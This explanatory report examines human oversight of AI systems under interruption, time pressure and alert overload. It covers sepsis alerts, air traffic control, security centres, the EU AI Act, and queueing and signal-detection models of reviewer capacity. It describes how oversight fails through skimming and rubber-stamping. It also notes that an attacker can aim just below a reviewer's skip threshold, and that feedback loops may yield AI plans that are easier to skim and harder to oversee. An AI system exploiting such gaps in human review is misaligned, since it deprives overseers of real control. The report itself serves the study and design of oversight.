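# Human oversight of AI under interruption, time pressure and alert overload

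## What a human in the loop is asked to do

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and correct it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and organisations elsewhere adopt it by choice. Very often, the system produces an output, such as a diagnosis or a proposed payment, and a person reads it and decides whether to approve it. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. Its safety depends on the reviewer catching the system's mistakes, which depends in turn on the reviewer's working conditions. Reviewers have other duties, limited time and other alerts to handle.

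### One alert on a hospital ward

Sepsis is a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs and often kills. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) describe TREWS, a program that looks for sepsis at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States. TREWS estimates each patient's risk from the health record and raises an alert when the risk is high and an organ shows signs of trouble. A doctor then opens a page and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information comes in.

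Suppose the doctor is halfway through ordering tests for another patient when the alert appears, with the phone ringing and two other alerts waiting. The doctor first has to notice the new alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this part of oversight as signal detection, in which the overseer has to pick out the cues that matter from everything on display and may miss them if the screen hides them, shows them late or shows them too briefly. The doctor then has to recall who the patient is and what the morning's examination ruled out.

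The third step is to find evidence that doesn't come from the system. The alert page lists the measurements the model used, but a wrong laboratory value on that list would distort both the model's output and the doctor's check of it. Clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed relied on seeing the patient. One emergency physician said the software "can't help you with what it can't see". Walking to the bedside takes minutes, but with more general tools this step can mean redoing the whole job. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that a reviewer can spot an error in a machine's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out, and working it out takes the time the tool was supposed to save.

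The doctor then judges whether a fast pulse and a fever mean sepsis or something much less serious. A mistake in either direction can harm the patient. Acting on the judgement requires authority as well as the means to act. On the TREWS page, only certain clinicians can place orders, so a nurse who is sure of the diagnosis still has to find one of them.

Finally, the doctor returns to the half-finished test order. According to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, someone who breaks off a task has to form an intention to resume it and remember where they stopped. Diagrams of AI oversight tend to leave out this return to the original task because the review is already over. But if the doctor forgets a test, the harm falls on a different patient from the one the alert was about.

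If the phone rings during the review, the doctor could switch to the call, postpone it, refuse it, pass it to a colleague, or talk while reading the alert. Only some of these responses let the doctor give the alert full attention. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* uses the same categories to record how nurses respond when someone interrupts a medication task.

### In the loop and on the loop

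In this report, *human in the loop* means a design in which a system's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed or approved it. *Human on the loop* means a design in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, the output never takes effect in the first design, but the system carries on in the second. For example, a computer that executes its suggestion only after a human approves it has a gate, while one that allows a few seconds for a veto and then goes ahead has a switch, even if their screens look alike.

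An overloaded gatekeeper either builds up a queue that a manager can see or starts approving things without checking them properly. When a watcher falls behind, nobody can tell until something goes wrong.

One person can hold both positions. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm every lane change, may overrule the choice of route, and cannot stop emergency braking in time. Oversight of the sepsis program is similarly mixed. The doctor must approve treatment, but the program determines which patients get no alert without anyone's approval.

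The term "in the loop" covers very different jobs. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to distinguish monitoring that changes nothing, a single human action at the end of the process, and a system that consults the person repeatedly. These arrangements differ in safety and legal responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and therefore sees harm to an individual late. A mandatory click guarantees very little oversight because, on Baum and Laux's account, a person who approves every item without judging any of them is in the loop but provides no oversight.

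### What the design takes for granted

A designer who counts the reviewer as a fixed safeguard, as dependable at four in the morning as at ten, makes five assumptions.

1. The reviewer's capacity is constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where errors are costly, separates the most that reviewers could handle from what they handle when tired or overloaded. A fixed safeguard has no such gap.
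2. There is enough time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, makes this a condition of real review: the window for a decision has to exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Comparing the two, and watching the length of the queue, shows whether it holds.
3. The reviewer can get at the evidence. Gaube and colleagues warn of cues that are hidden, delayed or scattered over several systems.
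4. No other task competes. Yet people typically do oversight alongside other work, as Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, point out. The overseers they followed were university tutors who checked an AI assistant's chats with students on top of teaching and marking.
5. The reviewer's judgement is independent of the system. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. A surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an AI-generated overlay could not. One safeguard, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's.

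A reviewer also needs competence and the power to stop the system in time, but those depend more on training and rank than on immediate pressure. The five assumptions tend to fail together. When a phone rings, the fourth assumption fails, and so does the second. A doctor who is short of time reads only the alert page without visiting the patient, and so also loses independent evidence and independent judgement.

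### The vocabulary

*Interpretive capacity* is how much material a person can read, understand and judge in a given time under given conditions. A doctor who can assess six alerts an hour in a quiet office might manage three on a busy ward. *Utilisation* is the share of a reviewer's available time that incoming work requires. If five alerts arrive each hour and each takes nine minutes to review, they require 45 minutes of the hour, so utilisation is 75 per cent.

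*Compression* means reducing many signals or a long record to a short summary that a busy person can act on. TREWS, for example, stars the measurements that most affect the predicted risk. To find them, it replaces each measurement in turn with the population average and calculates how much the predicted risk changes. The stars save the doctor time but don't show how the starred measurements rank.

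An *interruption* is an event that makes a person leave a task before it is finished. Definitions vary, and *Interruption science as a research field* adopts one, drawn from 247 earlier publications, that also requires the break to be unexpected. *Time is of the essence*, an observational study of hospital residents, counts a resident as interrupted if they drop a task to answer a pager, but not if they finish the task first. It classes a loud conversation that the resident only has to ignore as a distraction.

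Aviation has the clearest terms for unwanted alerts. A *conflict alert* automatically warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are predicted to come too close. EUROCONTROL (2017), the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, distinguishes two kinds of alert that waste attention. A *false alarm* is an alert raised when the condition it reports is absent, as when a radar reflection appears on the screen as a second aircraft. A *nuisance alert* is correct by the system's rule but gives the person no useful information, as when two military jets are close together because they are flying in formation. Better sensors help with radar reflections, but to prevent the alert about the jets, someone has to change the rule or switch it off for that flight.

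To *override* an alert or recommendation is to dismiss it and continue as before, rightly or wrongly. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert has overridden it whether the patient has sepsis or is having a panic attack, and the log records the same click in both cases.

*Alert fatigue* is reduced attention to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. For example, a nurse closes the twentieth pop-up of the shift without reading it. The narrower *cry-wolf effect* is a slower or missing response to true alerts caused by earlier false ones, as when an air traffic controller who has seen false conflict alerts all week first assumes that a real one is also false. *Automation bias* is relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A doctor might confirm sepsis because an alert suggests it, or never examine a patient because no alert came. *Situation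 awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A controller who has it sees one aircraft climbing, knows that another is crossing above it, and expects them to meet in three minutes.

### Three workplaces

Doctors and nurses on a hospital ward face several demands at once. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Sloane, Donkin and colleagues, 2023) mentions phone calls, text messages, pagers, electronic alerts, papers to sign and the delirious patient in the next room. Nurses assess patients and raise concerns, while doctors carry most of the responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. A cardiac arrest needs a response within seconds and a routine query can wait until evening, but a call or page often doesn't make clear which it is, so it is safest to treat everything as urgent. Missing a sign of sepsis can kill a patient,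 and acting on a wrong alert can lead to treatment the patient didn't need.

Air traffic controllers work in towers, where they handle take-offs and landings, and in radar rooms, where each team looks after a block of airspace called a sector. They continuously receive radar tracks, radio calls, flight data and aircraft from neighbouring sectors, and the aircraft keep moving while they decide what to do. *Chapter 2. General Control* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's order for controllers gives first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and leaves the ranking of other duties to good judgement. A conflict alert gives at most about two minutes' warning. In that time the controller has to take it in, choose a remedy, radio the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it, and the aircraft still has to turn. The worst result of a miss is a collision. The alert system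 is a backup for the controller, and EUROCONTROL wants planners to ignore it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. Anyone who lets an AI system handle more cases because a human will check them does the reverse, because they use the backup, in this case the human, to justify the extra load.

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes detecting, analysing and responding to incidents as the core of a SOC's work. Alerts come from firewalls, login systems and software on individual computers. In the common three-tier arrangement, which the security vendor Fluency Security describes in *Rethinking the SOC Three-Tier Model*, a first-tier analyst decides whether each alert is a real concern and whether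 it needs further action. The intruder sets the pace of an attack, and the analyst seldom knows how fast it is moving. A missed attack can lead to stolen data or disabled systems, and it may go unnoticed for weeks, so an analyst who wrongly closed an alert may never find out.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory and calculation can partly settle whether the five assumptions hold in such places. Theory can show where a design might fail, and a calculation can show when there is too much work for the available hours, provided that somebody has measured how long a proper review takes. Experiments are the best way to establish cause, because the researcher decides who gets interrupted, but they are usually unrealistic. Faas and colleagues object that most studies of oversight work are short laboratory sessions, away from participants' everyday jobs. Workplace records cover thousands of real alerts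 but rarely show whether an override was right. Fieldwork and interviews can explain why people clicked as they did, but only for a handful of people at one site. Accident and breach reports reconstruct a single failure in detail but leave out the shifts on which the same arrangement worked. Trials of remedies come closest to what a manager needs to know. Sloane and colleagues call for more of them in medicine, quoting the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera's view that "simply counting more interruptions is unlikely to be helpful."

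## The argument that oversight rules ignore human limits

Since the early 1980s, critics have argued that engineers give people checking jobs that people can't do well. The argument now concerns lawmakers too, because the EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to limit the harm that its other requirements fail to prevent. Pieced together from several authors, it runs like this:

1. An organisation may use an AI system that sometimes makes harmful mistakes, on the understanding that a person will catch them.
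2. To catch them, the person needs time, attention, skill, evidence and the authority to act.
3. Many reviewers lack at least one of these, and working with automation wears some of them down.
4. The rules demand a reviewer without making anyone check that the reviewer can do the job.
5. Some systems therefore run with a safeguard that exists mainly on paper, and when they cause harm, the reviewer takes the blame.

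The conclusion covers only some systems. It leaves open how many, and whether they would be safer with no reviewer at all.

### Bainbridge's ironies, and AI agents

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, draws at length on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) in its *TechDispatch #2/2025*. Bainbridge noticed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, often the hardest ones. They also ask the operator to check a computer that they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because nobody can follow the computer's working in real time and the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

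Lack of practice makes this worse. While the automation handles ordinary cases, operators lose skill and lose track of what is going on. When the automation fails, usually because something unusual has happened, they have to take over a difficult case while out of practice.

Bainbridge's point is strongest for tasks where an output can look fine and still be wrong. It is weaker where the mistake is visible in the output. For example, a clerk can reject a payment to a closed account without knowing how the software selected it.

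*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, such as editing files or making purchases. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. They have to approve individual actions, keep the agent's plan in mind and foresee side effects while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. In the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer", because users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention and get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they read, which are the skills that oversight needs.

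The argument also includes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired overseers approve any plan that reads well, training will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the next version of the system will be harder to oversee.

The paper presents this loop as a possibility, and the evidence for the wider claim is mixed. The paper cites programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. Gaube and colleagues cite a closer comparison, an observational study of doctors whose colonoscopy skills may have declined after they worked with AI. The best test would follow the same overseers for months and count how many planted errors they caught.

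Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they could still adapt.

### Blame and false security

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame when a system they barely control fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The EDPS sees the same pattern in the phrase "pilot error", which can hide poor training or a badly designed cockpit. It argues that if a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system let so many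 alerts pile up.

Elish also holds that people perform badly when they have to step into an emergency at the last minute. This is separate from the crumple zone argument, which is about fairness. Even a reviewer who catches 999 errors out of 1,000 may still take unfair blame for the one they miss.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight doesn't reliably prevent harm. But an agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, and so avoid harder questions about whether to use the algorithm at all. The oversight policy then creates a false sense of security and lets the agency avoid responsibility.

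The EDPS's example of IBM's Watson for Oncology fits Green's argument. The system recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many oncologists had neither the time nor the tools to challenge the system. Green's argument also implies that the providers would have tested the system more thoroughly if no doctor had been reviewing its recommendations, but the case can't show that.

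### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's oversight rule covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. It divides the work between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. A provider can build them into the system, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

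- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must each verify it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

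In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They find little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose automation bias and left out, for instance, the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. During the legislative process, the European Parliament referred to experiments and warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case, but the Act's final recitals omit this warning.

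Deployers have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support".

### What it leaves open

Article 14 does not mention workload, the time a review takes, or how many cases one person may handle. A provider could deliver a clear screen and a well-written warning about automation bias, and the deployer could then give one employee 400 cases a day to review on it. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

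A lawyer could still read a limit on workload into the Act's wording. Someone with ten seconds per case can hardly interpret the output correctly, and "necessary support" might include enough colleagues. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that the Act requires effective oversight, so a measure that fails to make people aware of automation bias doesn't satisfy it. But they also find that the explicit duty to deal with the bias falls on the provider, even though the deployer controls the tiredness, heavy workloads and poor working conditions that contribute to it. Providers may well do no more than print a notice about the bias.

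Enforcement would also be hard. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers make mistakes too. A court would need a pattern of decisions and, in many cases, an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider says its system should select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer might reasonably call that unfair or attribute it to the small numbers. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention.

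These rules do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

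Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on oversight could therefore still address workload.

### The regulator's list of false assumptions

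The EDPS paper from September 2025 shows that a European regulator shares much of the critics' diagnosis, though it isn't a legal interpretation. It lists twelve common assumptions as wrong or misleading. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. Others concern how people and machines work together: that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that explanations improve oversight, or that a human makes up for a system's defects. The rest concern operators, who are assumed to know what to do, be able to do it and have the right intentions.

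Oversight failed for different reasons in two of its cases. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data, staff had the formal power and the understanding to intervene. But management wanted volume, so many employees processed notices without proper review. More time per case would have helped the Polish advisers, at least where their managers allowed overrides, but in Australia management might have responded by raising the target.

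The EDPS picked these cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often oversight fails. High agreement with a system is also ambiguous evidence. An external audit found that Spanish police accepted 95 per cent of the ratings from Viogén, a tool that assesses domestic violence risk. The EDPS concedes that this may reflect justified trust.

The EDPS goes further than the Act on workload. It tells organisations to allow enough time for review and to adjust that time to the decision. For example, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The EDPS doesn't suggest any figures.

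### Replies to the critics

Many defenders of oversight accept most of this argument but reply that oversight works when its conditions are met. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants settled on four conditions. The overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change what the system does, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Time, resources, clear duties and well-designed tools make these conditions easier to meet.

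Gaube and colleagues, many of whom attended the seminar, turned its results into a framework. It separates three possible goals for an overseer, each harder than the last: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Evidence that people rarely achieve the third doesn't show that they can't achieve the first. The framework also relies less on the front-line reviewer, because developers can watch for trends across thousands of cases and compliance officers can order changes. They have time that the reviewer lacks, although they may act only after someone has been harmed.

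The authors tested the framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows that the template can expose bad designs, but not that the repaired designs prevent harm. The authors also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems made of several interacting AI agents. It remains disputed how often real workplaces meet the conditions, and whether an organisation should have to prove that it meets them before it relies on a reviewer.

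A different defence is that human overseers are worth having even if they are poor at spotting errors. A named person who can stop the system can act on a fault that someone else finds, such as when a patient complains or a colleague at another hospital rings. The Dagstuhl report lists accountability and human autonomy among the possible aims of oversight, alongside reducing risk. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's concern with over-reliance might reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to keep power from shifting to machines.

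This works well for the stop button but less well for accountability. In a talk at Dagstuhl, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective only if they are morally responsible, which requires control and knowledge. On that view, an organisation can't make a powerless reviewer truly accountable by naming them on a form, and blaming that reviewer makes them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues likewise want the law to assign responsibility without making reviewers scapegoats.

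Removing human reviewers has its own dangers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't test every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that some actions, such as deleting files or moving money, are hard or impossible to undo. Rules also don't cover every case. A welfare applicant may have no paperwork to prove hardship, and someone has to decide what to do. Few of the critics want to remove the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support overseers better, and Green questions whether some agencies should adopt the algorithm at all.

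### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about oversight often conflate three claims: that people miss errors, that they miss more under load, and that having a reviewer in name only is worse than having none. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Researchers can show that people miss errors by giving reviewers a set of outputs that includes known errors and counting how many they miss. Experiments on automation bias use this method, but work records can seldom provide such a count. A reviewer who misses 60 per cent of errors is still useful, because they stop the other 40 per cent.

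Testing the claim about load requires varying the workload while keeping the cases the same, preferably at several levels of load and with reviewers assigned at random. Comparing busy shifts with quiet ones isn't enough, because busy shifts may bring harder cases. Queueing calculations can't show whether overloaded reviewers respond by skimming. A reviewer who can't see the relevant evidence will miss the error at any pace, and extra staff won't help. Having too little to do may also be harmful. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare.

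Whether a nominal reviewer is worse than no reviewer depends on what the reviewer and the organisation do. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and every wrong decision does the same amount of harm. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | System errors that get through | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer; system makes 50 errors | 50 | 0 | 50 |
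| Same system; reviewer approves everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Same system; reviewer catches 40% of errors | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Same system; reviewer catches 40% of errors but overrides 4% of correct outputs | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Reviewer catches 40% of errors, but the organisation accepts a system that makes 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Having a reviewer who approves everything leaves as many errors as having no reviewer. Such a reviewer can increase errors only by changing what others do, for instance if managers buy a worse system or test less because they believe someone is checking. An active reviewer can also increase errors directly, by overriding too many correct outputs.

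Langer and colleagues propose measuring a system's performance with and without oversight, which would reveal the direct damage. This comparison would miss the effect on managers, because the system is the same in both cases. To test for that effect, researchers would have to compare organisations before and after an oversight rule took effect with similar organisations that had no such rule, and record which systems they bought and how thoroughly they tested them.

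## Calculating how much one reviewer can check

If AI outputs arrive faster than a reviewer can check them, the backlog will grow however careful or well trained the reviewer is. Long waits begin well before that point, because work arrives unevenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate these waits, and several papers from 2026 apply it to people who check AI output.

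### From workload to waiting time

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose AI tool drafts work quickly but whose people still have to check it. They use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s and gives the average time a piece of work waits before someone starts on it:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + cₛ²)/2 × m/C

- W is the average wait, not counting the review itself.
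- m is the average attention an output needs, in minutes.
- C is capacity, the minutes of attention a reviewer can give per minute of clock time. It equals 1 for a reviewer with no interruptions.
- ρ (rho) is utilisation. It equals λm/C, where λ (lambda) is the number of outputs that arrive per minute.
- cₛ² shows how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, so it is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

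Suppose 12 outputs arrive each hour and take an average of four minutes each to check, with cₛ² equal to 1, so that the middle term (the variability factor) is also 1. The reviewer is busy for 48 minutes of the hour, which is 80 per cent utilisation. The first term is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the average wait is 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 minutes. That is four times the average checking time, even though the reviewer has 12 spare minutes an hour. If five outputs arrive together at half past nine, the reviewer can't use idle time from nine o'clock to check them.

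Bartolucci and Vivo don't model interruptions, but a lower C can represent them. If phone calls take six minutes of every hour, C falls to 0.9 and utilisation rises to 48/54, or 89 per cent. The average wait more than doubles, to about 36 minutes. The six minutes have to include the time the reviewer takes to find their place again after each call. Even then, 36 minutes is probably too low, because the calculation spreads the lost time evenly over the hour, while a real six-minute call stops all reviewing until it ends.

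If 14 outputs arrive each hour, with the same interruptions from phone calls, they need 56 minutes of work and the reviewer has 54. The queue grows without limit, but by an average of only half an output an hour, so a manager could easily mistake the first day's backlog for bad luck. Without the calls, the reviewer would just about cope, at 93 per cent utilisation, and outputs would wait an average of 56 minutes.

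Hiring a second reviewer would end the overload, but perhaps not for long. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. That argument applies to places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A hospital's caseload doesn't grow that way, and its staffing may keep up.

Variation in review times makes waits longer at any level of utilisation. If every review in the first example took exactly four minutes, the wait would be eight minutes instead of 16. The formula assumes that outputs arrive independently. For work that comes in bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo use an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, which replaces the 1 in (1 + cₛ²) with a measure of how bunched the arrivals are. If that measure were 3, the 16-minute wait would become 32 minutes.

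AI can add to this unevenness. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that takes a long time to repair later. The average time per task, including repairs, falls to 51 minutes. Even so, when one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional repair delays every task behind it. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to about three, because a nearly overloaded team gains more from the lower average than it loses to the repairs.

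### What a shorter review lets through

The reviewer can also keep the queue down by spending less time on each output. For the errors that survive a review, Bartolucci and Vivo use this formula:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p(r) is the share of outputs that still contain an error after r minutes of review. p₀ is the share before review, and p∞ is the share that would remain however long the review lasted. κ (kappa) is the reviewer's skill, which sets how quickly they find errors, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

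If p₀ is 10 per cent, p∞ is 1 per cent and κ is 0.5 per minute, about 6.5 per cent of outputs still contain an error after a one-minute review, and about 2.2 per cent do after four minutes. The first minute lowers the error rate by 3.5 percentage points and the fourth by only 0.8, so cutting a minute from a long review leaves far fewer extra errors than cutting a minute from a short one.

If the interrupted reviewer with 12 outputs an hour switches to one-minute reviews, utilisation drops to 22 per cent and the average wait falls from 36 minutes to about 20 seconds. Nearly three times as many errors get through, but a manager who watches only the queue would think the problem was solved. A smaller cut, to three-minute reviews, would be enough to keep up with 14 outputs an hour and would leave errors in 3.0 per cent of them.

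The smooth curve is an assumption. If errors can be found only by opening a patient's record, and opening it takes two minutes, a one-minute review finds none of them and the real loss is greater than the formula predicts.

### Why a rational reviewer checks less when the queue is long

Bartolucci and Vivo next let the reviewer decide how long to spend on each draft. The reviewer glances at the draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that escapes causes a loss of K, and each minute of review adds a loss of θ (theta) because it delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer picks the review time r that minimizes the total loss, θr + Kπe^(−κr).

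The solution is to approve a draft unread if π is below θ/(κK), and to spend more time on riskier drafts above that level. For example, let K be 100 and κ again 0.5 per minute. In a quiet hour, with θ at 1, the reviewer skips drafts with less than a 2 per cent chance of error. They spend 1.8 minutes on a draft with a 5 per cent chance of error and 4.6 minutes on one with a 20 per cent chance. If θ rises to 4, the cut-off rises to 8 per cent. The reviewer then approves the 5 per cent draft unread and spends 1.8 minutes on the 20 per cent draft.

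A rise of that size is plausible. In the model, θ depends on the inverse square of spare capacity, so halving the spare time roughly quadruples the burden of each minute of review. In the earlier example, six minutes of phone calls cut the reviewer's spare time from 12 minutes an hour to six. Skipping drafts frees some time again, which lowers θ, and the model's solution is the point where the two effects balance. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. The cut-off rises from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent, so the reviewer approves a draft with a 30 per cent chance of error without reading it.

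This reviewer knows the drafts may be wrong and has decided that their time is better spent elsewhere, so they don't have automation bias. A lighter workload would change that decision, but the warnings about automation bias that the AI Act requires wouldn't.

The reviewer's choice depends on accurate values for π and K. Errors in a draft that reads well can be easy to miss at a quick glance, so π may be far too low. K may also be too low, because an employee whose manager counts finished cases, and who never hears about the errors they missed, has little reason to treat an escaped error as serious. Bartolucci and Vivo add that an attacker who learns the cut-off can aim just below it, and they suggest checking some low-risk items at random.

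### When real problems are rare

In alert work, much of the queue may consist of false alarms. Suppose a security tool examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are real attacks. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless events. On average that makes 9.9 true alerts and 99.9 false alarms. The probability that an alert is real is therefore

9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9 per cent.

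People tend to expect something nearer 99 per cent because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to a small computer site with a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

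Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems far more than the detection rate does. In the example of 10,000 events, raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes the share of alerts that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises it to about half. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the problem persists and mentions one large centre where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

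At four minutes each, the 110 alerts take seven hours and 20 minutes to check. An eight-hour shift with six minutes of interruptions an hour leaves seven hours and 12 minutes, so one analyst looking for ten attacks would fall eight minutes behind. Axelsson believed that a person in this position would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them all. The calculation covers only time, so it can't confirm this predicted cry-wolf effect.

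The same arithmetic also shows how a reviewer can help. If the analyst is as accurate as the tool and judges from separate evidence, about 91 per cent of the alerts that pass both checks are real. The second check may add almost nothing if the analyst only rereads the data that set off the alert.

Rare errors create another problem, because even a very accurate reviewer of AI outputs can make the results worse. If a system makes 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who rejects 99 per cent of the wrong outputs and 1 per cent of the correct ones will stop nearly every error but also reject about 100 correct outputs. The review then does more harm than good unless a missed error is at least about ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

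### Poor discrimination or a shifted threshold

A reviewer may approve a wrong output because it looks right to them, or because they have doubts but not enough to reject it. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Gaube and colleagues use it to describe how overseers notice cues. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it for studying how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. For unfairness, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no right answer to score against.

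The theory needs two figures: H, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F, the share of correct outputs that they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. *Discrimination*, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The *threshold*, c, is how much evidence of an error they want before they reject. The higher it is, the more they let through. These four reviewers are invented:

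| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (H) | Correct outputs rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
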